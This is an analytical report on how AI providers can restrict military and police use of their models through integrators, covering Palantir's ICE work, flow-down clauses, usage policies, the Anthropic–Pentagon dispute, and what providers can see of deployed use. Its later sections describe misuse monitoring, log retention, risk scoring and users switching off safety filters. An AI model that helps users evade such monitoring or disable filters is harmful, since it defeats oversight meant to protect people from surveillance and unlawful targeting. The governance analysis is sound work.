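The integrator knows its customers better than the provider does, and it has its own responsibility to respect human rights. Repeating all of the integrator's due diligence would be wasteful, but the provider can't easily tell whether the integrator has done it.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) gives a fair idea of what to check. It covers governments and companies that buy and use AI but do not develop it. An integrator fits this description only partly, since it builds its own software around the model, but most of the recommendations are still relevant.

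Companies should know which AI systems they use, assess the possible harm before and during use, and write human rights requirements into their tenders. They should ask suppliers for documentation that helps explain how a system works, and this should take priority over trade secrets where the risks are high. The Working Group also recommends a complaints channel and, in sectors such as criminal justice, board-level oversight.

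Its recommendations to governments are stricter. Governments should disclose which AI systems they buy and use, arrange independent oversight, and set specific limits for law enforcement, border control and conflict areas. They should also shift the burden of proof to companies and public authorities when people say that AI has harmed them.

A provider could turn these recommendations into a list of documents to request, but it shouldn't expect to receive all of them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that many businesses were only beginning to identify the effects of the AI they buy, and that defence and intelligence agencies use AI with "minimal, if any, transparency". It also stressed that businesses "cannot outsource their responsibilities to respect human rights". That remark was about companies that use AI to screen their business partners, but it applies equally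 to a provider that leaves the screening to an integrator.

The OECD's idea of control points offers a partial shortcut. These are places in a supply chain where a few companies deal with many others, and where regulators or auditors are already active or soon will be. In the minerals trade, for example, a manufacturer can't visit every mine but can check whether smelters vet their suppliers properly. If the companies at a control point do their due diligence well, the OECD says, other companies can take "some comfort" that they need not examine everyone beyond it.

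A large defence integrator may supply dozens of agencies, but it isn't comparable to a smelter as a control point, for two reasons. First, a smelter is useful as a control point partly because outsiders audit it, whereas EU due diligence rules and the AI Act mostly don't cover military platforms, and official secrecy keeps many auditors out. Second, the OECD also names foundation models, the large general-purpose models that providers develop, as possible control points. The provider and the integrator could therefore each rely on the other's checks, and nobody would have examined the army using the model.

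The provider can reasonably accept the integrator's work as evidence if it can test that evidence. It might ask for a redacted past assessment, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and ask which sales the integrator has refused. An integrator that has reviewed hundreds of government customers and never turned one down may have been lucky, but more likely its review does not affect its decisions.

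### Palantir and immigration enforcement

On paper, Palantir would do well in such a review. Its human rights policy endorses the UN Guiding Principles and rules out some kinds of work. In a letter to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Palantir (2025) said it reduces risk in four ways: it designs privacy into its products, examines customers before work begins, reviews new uses, and responds to concerns about how others use its software. It also said it builds its software so that human experts make the most consequential decisions.

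Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a harder test. Since 2011, Palantir has worked for the part of ICE that investigates crimes such as smuggling. Another part, Enforcement and Removal Operations, arrests and deports people. In 2020, Palantir told Amnesty International that it had "purposefully declined" contracts with that division, partly because of the risk of disproportionate immigration enforcement.

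In April 2025, Palantir took on work for the same division when ICE expanded an existing contract, for about $30 million, to get a prototype called ImmigrationOS. The prototype was meant to help select people for arrest, track those who leave the country on their own, and manage cases from identification to removal. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), which reproduces letters between Amnesty and the company, argues that Palantir knew about the risks and should have refused the work.

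Palantir replied that it supports institutions, not particular administrations, that it is "not an oversight authority", and that walking away from contentious work does not lead to better outcomes. It denied that its work for ICE enabled the monitoring of student activists or that it provided the platform for "Catch and Revoke", a State Department effort to cancel visas. Amnesty International then removed its claim that ImmigrationOS could gather intelligence from open sources, but maintained that Palantir's products were implicated in the visa effort because ICE carries out the arrests. It called on Palantir to end the relationship.

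Palantir offered another defence in a 2020 blog post, writing that it acts as "a data processor, not a data controller", because its customers decide what to do with their data. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) criticises this defence. The distinction matters in data protection law, but the UN Guiding Principles contain no such exception. The center wants Palantir to assess specific contracts, set enforceable limits on use, audit what customers do and publish its methods without revealing secrets.

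The most specific evidence comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that later questioned Palantir. Palantir told the EFF that ICE uses a tool called ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", to find likely addresses of particular people, such as those with final deportation orders. But according to sworn testimony in Oregon, ICE agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps, and its data included records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A leaked user guide included instructions for turning off filters and displaying every target in a "Special Operations" dataset.

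Palantir said the law is only "the floor" for its risk assessments and pointed to its permanent audit logs. The EFF objected that logs protect nobody unless someone uses them to find abuse and makes changes in response. It also said Palantir had mostly not answered its questions about what reports of misuse the company had received and how it had responded.

Refusing a contract does not set government policy. Palantir refused to work with this same division in 2020, and the government found other ways to carry out deportations. A company can therefore turn down a contract and still accept Palantir's reasonable argument that a contractor should not set policy for an elected government. Amnesty International agrees that setting policy isn't Palantir's role.

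These exchanges suggest several things a provider should ask any integrator, although none of them concerns another company's model and the critics are campaigners who have made mistakes. The provider needs notice when an integrator starts working for a new agency or a new branch of an existing one, because Palantir's 2020 position was badly out of date by 2025. It should also ask whether users can switch off the filters. If an integrator says it is not an oversight authority, the provider should not assume that the integrator will tell it about abuse.

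### Who approves the sale, and what should stop it?

The person who approves a risky sale should not earn commission on it. The OECD advises companies to make senior managers responsible for due diligence and to consider a dedicated committee with independent outside experts. For a military platform, the committee would need someone who knows the law of war and someone who knows the region. It should record its reasons and the facts it relied on so that a later reviewer can check whether those facts have changed. Some companies tighten their pre-sale review only after something has gone wrong, as Microsoft did after reports about the Israeli military's use of its cloud.

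The committee can also approve part of a deal, such as licensing the model for translation and watchlist matching but not for target nomination. This works only if the integrator keeps the functions separate, so that translations made for the border police do not reach the army's target list.

The standards are vague about when to refuse. The OECD suggests that companies "consider" declining particular users where the risk of misuse is significant, and staying out of places where human rights cannot be respected. A provider needs firmer rules than this, preferably ones it has written before a large contract is on the table. Reasonable grounds for refusal would include:

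- The integrator won't reveal what kind of agency will use the model.
- The use is incompatible with human rights in itself. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights puts mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time remote facial recognition in this category.
- The end user has a recent record of the abuse that the platform would make easier, and it could switch off the safeguards.
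- A mistake could kill someone, and nobody outside the unit using the platform checks for mistakes.

*When algorithms go to war*, which the Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote with Privacy International, goes further and calls on companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until international rules and effective safeguards exist. That would rule out supplying any army with AI that nominates targets. The main objection is that a careful army might kill fewer civilians with good software than without it.

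A provider that accepts this objection still needs evidence that its end user is a careful army. If the platform is classified, the provider will often have only the integrator's word. It should then still refuse to supply target nomination because it can't tell whether the army is careful, which is a narrower reason than PAX's.

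## Can a provider's usage terms bind an end user that signed with someone else?

Usage terms usually don't bind such an end user directly, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it, a rule that lawyers call privity. Suppose a provider licenses a model to an integrator on condition that nobody uses it to track protesters, and a police force then does so on the integrator's platform. The police made no promise to the provider, so the provider generally has no claim against them. It can sue the integrator if the integrator broke its own promises, or cut off the integrator's access.

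In 2023, OpenAI prohibited military use of its models. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and sold access to it through its own cloud service, Azure OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI employees have since revealed that the Pentagon used the models through Azure, where OpenAI's policies did not apply. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban in 2024.

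### How can the provider extend its terms?

The standard tool is a flow-down clause, which obliges the integrator to impose the provider's conditions on its own customers. The police then make their promise to the integrator, so only the integrator can enforce the conditions against them, and it is unlikely to sue a valuable customer. The integrator may also soften the wording, or the government's standard terms may override it. If the integrator leaves the conditions out, the provider can sue for breach of contract, but a court would probably award little in damages because a wrongful arrest costs the provider almost nothing. Threatening to end the licence gives the provider more leverage than suing.

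An end-user undertaking is a short, separate promise from the end user to the provider. It creates a contract between the two, which they would otherwise lack, so the provider can enforce the promise. Undertakings are hard to get because an agency may refuse to sign anything with a company it isn't paying, and a secret end user can't sign without revealing itself. Courts are also reluctant to order an army to stop using a tool, especially in wartime. The undertaking is still useful as proof that the end user knew the conditions, which makes a later suspension easier to justify.

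Alternatively, the integrator's contract with the end user can let the provider enforce the conditions itself. English law has allowed this since 1999, and American courts recognise similar rights for "intended beneficiaries". But a subcontractor generally can't sue the US government under a contract it did not sign, and many commercial contracts exclude third-party rights. In principle, a similar clause could let a wrongly arrested person enforce the terms, though few companies would agree to that.

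Information and audit rights help the provider check whether anyone is following the conditions. The integrator has to name its end users, report new uses and complaints, and let an auditor inspect its records. The provider can enforce these rights against the integrator, but the integrator can't hand over classified information that the law forbids it to share. An audit may show that the platform has the right filters without showing how officers used it.

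A right to suspend or terminate is the strongest tool because the provider can use it without going to court. It works best if the provider hosts the model, and much less well if the integrator or a cloud host runs it. If the provider can only cut off the whole integrator, it will hesitate, because the integrator's hospital customers would lose the model along with its police customers. The integrator also has reason to resist giving the provider this right, because the standard disputes clause in US federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute ends, and the provider could switch off the model in the meantime.

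### A model set of clauses

The last section's hypothetical platform, which a border police force and an army use for translation, watchlist matching and target nomination, would need terms roughly like these between the provider and the integrator:

1. The integrator may supply the model only to the end users, and for the functions, in the attached list. It needs the provider's written consent to add to the list.
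2. Nobody may use the model to select people for detention or attack because of their ethnicity, religion, political views or peaceful protest. Nobody may act on a nominated target until a trained person has reviewed the evidence, with enough time and authority to reject it.
3. These limits apply even where national law permits the use. A later change in the law does not relax them.
4. The integrator must put the limits into its contract with each end user, in words that are no weaker, and give them priority over any conflicting term. It must send the provider a copy of that part of the contract before it switches on access.
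5. Each end user must confirm the limits in a signed letter to the provider. If the end user's identity is secret, a security-cleared reviewer whom both companies accept may hold the letter.
6. The integrator must tell the provider within five working days about any new kind of use, disabled safeguard or credible report of serious harm. If the law prevents it from giving details, it must say that it is withholding them, where it lawfully can.
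7. Each year an independent, security-cleared auditor must check the limits and tell the provider whether the integrator and its customers have kept them, without describing operations.
8. The provider may suspend one end user or one function if it reasonably suspects a breach. It may act immediately where lives are at risk, and otherwise after ten days' notice. The integrator must build the platform so that a suspension does not affect other customers.
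9. The provider owes no damages for a suspension in good faith. Both companies must preserve relevant records and cooperate in providing a remedy to anyone harmed.

A small provider will not get all of this from a large defence contractor. The most valuable terms are probably the list of approved end users, the duty to report and the right to suspend, because none of them requires an army to sign anything. The provider will probably have to give up the signed letter first. Governments will object most strongly to limits that still apply after the law changes.

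How the platform is engineered matters more than the numbers. If it serves all its customers through a single account, the provider has a contractual right to suspend the army but cannot do so without also suspending the border police.

### What do the published policies prohibit?

Most integrators get the provider's published usage policy rather than negotiating clauses like these. These policies differ a good deal. The table covers Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*; OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20; Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); and Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models.

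| | Weapons | Surveillance and policing | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans developing weapons, and developing or operating software for them, including for targeting | Bans tracking people without consent, predictive policing, and suggesting whom to investigate or arrest | Tailored contracts with certain government customers, if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate |
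| OpenAI | Bans developing, buying or using weapons | Bans real-time remote biometric identification in public; all police and intelligence uses need approval | Case by case, for one partner and one use, sometimes with written terms |
| Google | No separate rule, but bans facilitating violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No specific one, but Google may allow uses whose public benefits substantially outweigh the harm |
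| Meta (Llama) | Bans military uses | Bans espionage, and handling sensitive personal data without any consent the law requires | US national security agencies and their contractors, since November 2024 |

Anthropic's published rules are the strictest. They list "battlefield management" among the forbidden kinds of tracking, so read literally, they exclude much of what a platform like Maven is for. Military customers can use Claude for such work only under the exception for contracts with "governmental customers", and the terms of those contracts are mostly secret. The exception's wording leaves it unclear what applies when the agency's only contract is with an integrator.

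Anthropic says its policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude. This can't bind an agency that never agreed to it, but it puts the integrator on notice that its customers' conduct falls under the policy, and gives Anthropic grounds to suspend access.

OpenAI, by contrast, requires approval for a platform that lets third parties use its models directly, but not for an application merely because it has a model built in. An integrator's police platform could therefore avoid the rule on intermediaries. It would still need approval under the separate rule on law enforcement uses, which is more useful because it depends on what the product is for.

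Google's policy is the hardest to take literally. Police routinely monitor suspects without their consent, so a strict reading would exclude most investigations, while the public-benefit exception could allow nearly all of them. Google's earlier commitments were firmer. AllSides' *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the company removed a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance, and uses that contravene principles of international law and human rights.

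### What can an open-weight licence still control?

Meta can't switch off copies of a model once it has published the weights, but its licence still applies. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model for prohibited purposes "or allow others to use" it for them. This works as a short flow-down clause, because an integrator that knowingly lets its customer break the rules breaks them too.

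A licence can also distinguish between users. When Meta opened Llama to American national security work in November 2024, its partners included Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*. The exception covered uses with quite different levels of risk. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, while Scale AI was fine-tuning it for missions such as planning operations. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* includes a restriction on companies and people based in the European Union, but expressly exempts end users of products that contain the model. Meta can therefore decide which companies in the chain its terms cover.

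Enforcement is the weak point. Meta's policy gives an email address for reporting violations, so Meta depends on somebody noticing and reporting them. It could then withdraw the licence and sue for copyright infringement, which would worry an American defence contractor with assets and a reputation to lose, but a foreign intelligence service that downloaded the model would have little to fear. The OECD accepts that licence terms may be hard to enforce for fully downloadable systems.

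### How did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

The Defense Department put pressure on Anthropic over its contractual limits. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the department through Palantir since late 2024, and signed a direct $200 million contract with it in July 2025. Limits in the direct contract would not automatically have applied to officers using Claude through Palantir. Which limits applied to them depended on what Anthropic and Palantir had agreed and which terms Palantir had passed on to the department. Neither company has published those terms.

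In early 2026 the department adopted an AI strategy that rejected suppliers' policies in general. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the department wanted no usage restrictions beyond those in statute and planned to put language permitting "any lawful use" into its contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* reported that, by late February, officials said Anthropic's rivals Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems.

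Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out on February 26 in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because it is mostly legal.

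The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei objected to their reliability. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also wrote that the department makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

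The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. According to Scientific American, a senior official told Axios that Anthropic's limits had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a company.

Anthropic and the department also argued about emergencies. A defence official said that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei answered, in effect, that officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defence. The concern is reasonable whichever side is right, because an officer with a few minutes to respond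 to a missile can't wait for a supplier's lawyers.

The grey areas were also real. Scientific American quoted Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University as saying that armies of lawyers were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, pointed to a gap in the weapons exception. An AI system can generate an enormous list of targets for humans to approve, as the Israeli military's Lavender system reportedly did. Because a person approves each strike, the system is not a fully autonomous weapon, even if the approval takes only a few seconds. Anthropic's limit would therefore not have excluded target nomination, the riskiest function of the hypothetical platform.

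The two sides disagreed little about current use. Amodei said in a television interview that Anthropic supported 98% to 99% of the military's uses, and that he knew of no real case in which a user had come up against the limits (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'*). Anthropic also said that, to the best of its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission. This evidence is limited because Anthropic may not have known about a mission inside a classified system.

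Emails between Amodei and Michael, which came out in one of Anthropic's lawsuits on June 30, 2026, support the view that the dispute was about who decides how Claude may be used. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic* that Amodei consistently ruled out the same two uses, while the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude, so access was not the main problem.

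The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to drop its limits. If the company refused, the Pentagon threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or label it a supply chain risk. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute led to the supply chain designation, court cases and Claude's eventual removal from Maven.

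### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the same day, and published parts of the contract on February 28. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are much the same as Anthropic's. But the contract also lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", so the limits on its use depend heavily on how the exceptions are worded.

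The limit on weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department stopped requiring human control in some case, the published limit would no longer cover that case. The original text on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", which also refers to existing law.

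OpenAI strengthened the wording on March 2. The new text bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. This is an improvement because it directly addresses Amodei's example of legal surveillance. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still let the department use the system on information about Americans that an agency collects while watching someone else, and the new sentence still opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

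OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, examined this claim and pointed to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". Parties can agree to apply an old version of a rule, but they normally have to say so. The published excerpt gives a specific date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The years attached to the surveillance statutes are part of their names, and "applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law at the time of use. Unless an unpublished clause fixes the date, OpenAI's reading looks optimistic.

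Protections outside the contract's wording may matter more. OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own safety filters, and involves security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected drone could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre. OpenAI can also end the contract if the government breaks it. All these protections depend on OpenAI dealing directly with the end user. An integrator running a copy of the model in its own classified environment would have to reproduce them.

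OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic's contracts are not public. In its favour, OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and opposed the supply chain designation.

Google's agreement, which became public in late April, is reportedly weaker. It permits "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Under the wording PYMNTS quoted, the Pentagon "should not" use the system to monitor the American population en masse or to run autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Lawyers normally write "shall not" for a prohibition, and "should not" is closer to a recommendation. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies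 only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the clause does not rule out mass surveillance under human oversight.

Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that Google must also help modify its safety filters at the government's request and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

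### Should the government decide which lawful uses to allow?

The best argument for "all lawful purposes" is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain the armed forces, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. If each supplier writes its own limits, a platform that uses four models could face four sets of rules for the same mission. Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. OpenAI made the argument more calmly in its July 2026 principles for national security work, where it wrote that as long as governments answer to their publics and act within the rule of law, hard choices about force and privacy "belong to them". Amodei accepts that private companies can't go on deciding these questions for long and that Congress should set the limits.

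This argument explains why a company shouldn't command an army better than it explains why a company should have to sell the army anything it wants. If a company refuses to supply a use, the government is still free to pursue it by other means. That freedom would mean little if only one company made adequate models, but in this case several rivals were willing to replace Anthropic, and OpenAI did so within hours.

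The main counterargument is that legality and respect for human rights are different tests under the UN Guiding Principles. In the arrest list example, the interior ministry detained 120 peaceful marchers, quite possibly legally under local law. A provider that had promised the ministry "any lawful use" would have had no contractual ground to object.

Defenders of the clause can reply that the United States is not that ministry. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction by giving priority to democratic partners and saying that alliance with the United States is not enough. But even in a democracy, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. After Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2013, the US government defended it as legal, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. In the meantime,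 a supplier bound by "any lawful use" would have had to rely on the interpretation that the court later rejected.

People in other countries also have a human right to privacy, but American surveillance law gives them few of the protections Americans have. Anthropic's limit does not help them either, because Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans and expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence. By international standards, both companies' red lines on surveillance leave out most of the world's population. OpenAI's principles go further in one respect by ruling out support for war crimes and other gross violations of human rights or the law of war, wherever the victims are.

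Anthropic negotiated its limits before deployment, but its customer then demanded new terms. The OECD advises negotiating such limits before deployment where national law and international standards conflict. If the law changes after deployment, the OECD tells companies to encourage the government to meet its human rights obligations, and to consider withdrawing if human rights cannot be respected.

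The OECD's advice is mostly about laws that contradict the standards, for example by requiring a company to do something abusive. American law allowed the government to carry out mass surveillance but did not require Anthropic to assist. A company in that position can both obey the law and respect human rights by excluding that use from the contract. An "any lawful use" clause removes this option, so the conflict comes from the contract rather than the law.

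A provider could reasonably compromise by leaving operations to the government but keeping a short, precisely worded list of prohibited uses that all parties agree to in advance. No one would then have to call the provider in the middle of a missile attack. The parties could still argue about what the words mean, and the provider would still have to find a customer willing to sign.

### Do US procurement rules require "any lawful use" terms?

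No general rule appears to require them across the US government, although one nearly did. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies buy through, proposed an AI clause on March 6, 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic. The clause would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including terms of sale the government had already agreed to, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

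American procurement lawyers use "flow down" for terms that pass from the government through the contractor to its suppliers. The March draft would have sent the government's terms to the model provider this way, while the provider's usage policy moved along the same chain in the opposite direction. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) noted that the draft's definition of a service provider included companies that license AI to the government only indirectly.

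The integrator could not have complied with both a usage policy that forbids certain lawful uses and a government clause that allows all lawful uses. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, although its only agreement with that provider was a set of standard online terms it could not negotiate.

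After objections from industry, GSA published a much narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft limits the government's licence to the purposes and scope of the particular contract and to the model's commercially available features. The draft also replaces the single category of service provider with four roles, each with its own flow-down clause: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it, and the company that delivers the finished product. The rules apply only when a language model processes government data, and not when the model is incidental to the purchase or part of a common product such as a word processor.

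GSA issued the clause on October 1 as a change to its acquisition rules that it could use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 and includes further changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Industry had objected to the broad licence, so GSA probably did not restore it at that stage.

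The Pentagon, by contrast, treats "any lawful use" as a condition of doing business, and its agreements with OpenAI and Google both contain a version of the phrase. This is the current leadership's policy rather than a statute, so later leadership could drop it. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled. Until Congress acts, the contract is the main place to set limits beyond existing law.

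An integrator that promises the Pentagon any lawful use of a model can't also accept a stricter flow-down clause from the model's provider without breaking one of the two commitments. It has to persuade the provider to grant an exception, persuade the Pentagon to accept the restriction, or use another model. The last option is easiest when competitors offer similar models on looser terms, which gives providers a reason to weaken their limits before anyone asks.

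The narrower GSA approach leaves more room for the provider's conditions. If the government buys only a translation tool for visa documents, its licence does not extend to picking out people to arrest, and the provider and integrator can write that restriction into the product description. The four-role structure could also help a provider identify its end users, because an integrator that has to pass the developer's clause to the company behind the model can hardly avoid telling that company that a federal agency is the customer.

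## How much can a provider see once its model is in use?

A provider can't act on a breach of its terms until it learns of one, and Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the US military used Claude in its classified systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply chain designation, the company could not view the Defense Department's prompts to Claude. Its usage policy was a "purely contractual" limit that the company had no technical means to enforce.

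These findings rest largely on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had an interest in making these claims, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage the model. But the government did not contradict Ramasamy, though it knows its own systems and had strong reason to do so.

### What does each delivery route reveal?

The table shows the usual position on each route, though a contract can change it.

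| | Provider's own interface | Cloud marketplace | Government or classified cloud | Customer's own servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, unless the customer has zero data retention | Often no, with exceptions for some models | Normally no | No | No |
| Volume of use | Yes | Usually, through billing | Totals at most | Only if the contract requires reports | No |
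| Account identity | Usually the integrator's | Often the integrator's | The integrator's at most | The licence holder's | No |
| End user's identity | If the integrator reveals it | If the integrator reveals it | If secrecy rules allow | If the contract requires it | No |
| Purpose | Clues in the prompts | Mostly what the integrator declares | What the integrator declares | What the integrator declares | No |
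| Consequences | Only from outside reports | Only from outside reports | Only from outside reports | Only from outside reports | Only from outside reports |

When customers use the provider's own interface, prompts and answers pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can log them. Many customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that software still analyses each prompt and response before discarding it. An automatic filter can therefore block individual requests, but the provider's staff cannot later check what a customer, such as a police force, asked.

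Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't read the scores. They may contain useful evidence of misuse, but only the department or its contractors could look at it. In a statement about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers.

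Even with a full log, a provider would miss a good deal. If an integrator serves 40 agencies through one account, the provider sees one customer. A request to list everyone who phoned a certain number on Friday could come from a kidnapping investigation or from a crackdown on protesters. The provider also can't tell from a log of prompts whether police then arrested anyone.

### Who should keep the logs?

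On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, including for customers that had zero data retention. It wanted to see more of what its commercial customers were doing, and some of them objected. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the logs, but a small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system flags something. Each access leaves a permanent record.

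The change was bigger for users of Amazon's Bedrock marketplace, where InfoQ (2026) describes zero data retention as the default. AWS documentation showed Claude Fable 5 as unavailable unless the account switched to a setting called "provider_data_share". Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS, so the setting's name may overstate Anthropic's access.

In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of models because they feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through Palantir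 software. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and Booz Allen barred its employees from using the commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on customers' data by default, though they collect anonymised metadata.

This dispute was about trade secrets, but investigating a human rights abuse would require the same logs. An irrevocable guarantee is worse for that purpose than an ordinary one, because the provider could not start keeping records even after a credible report that police were misusing the platform.

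Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

Sending warnings to the customer makes sense for a bank, which wants to know if a thief is using its account. It works badly when the customer is an interior ministry committing the abuse, because the ministry would receive the warning about its own conduct. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as signals the software looks for, but not the tracking of protesters.

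As of November 2026, eligible customers could still get zero data retention temporarily for their internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that certain products built on Claude may extend this option to their own customers, so an integrator's customers could also avoid having their logs kept. The 30-day retention rule covers Anthropic's own services and the three big commercial cloud marketplaces. It doesn't appear to have given Anthropic any view of classified systems.

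### Claude, Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the system runs on Amazon's cloud and gives troops a single picture drawn from many sensors, and describes Claude as "deeply integrated" into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Claude is one of several AI tools in Maven that propose targets, rank them by importance and suggest suitable weapons.

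The US campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies had six months to comply, so Claude was still in place. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by April 6. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, since many officers work at once and may have prepared targets weeks earlier.

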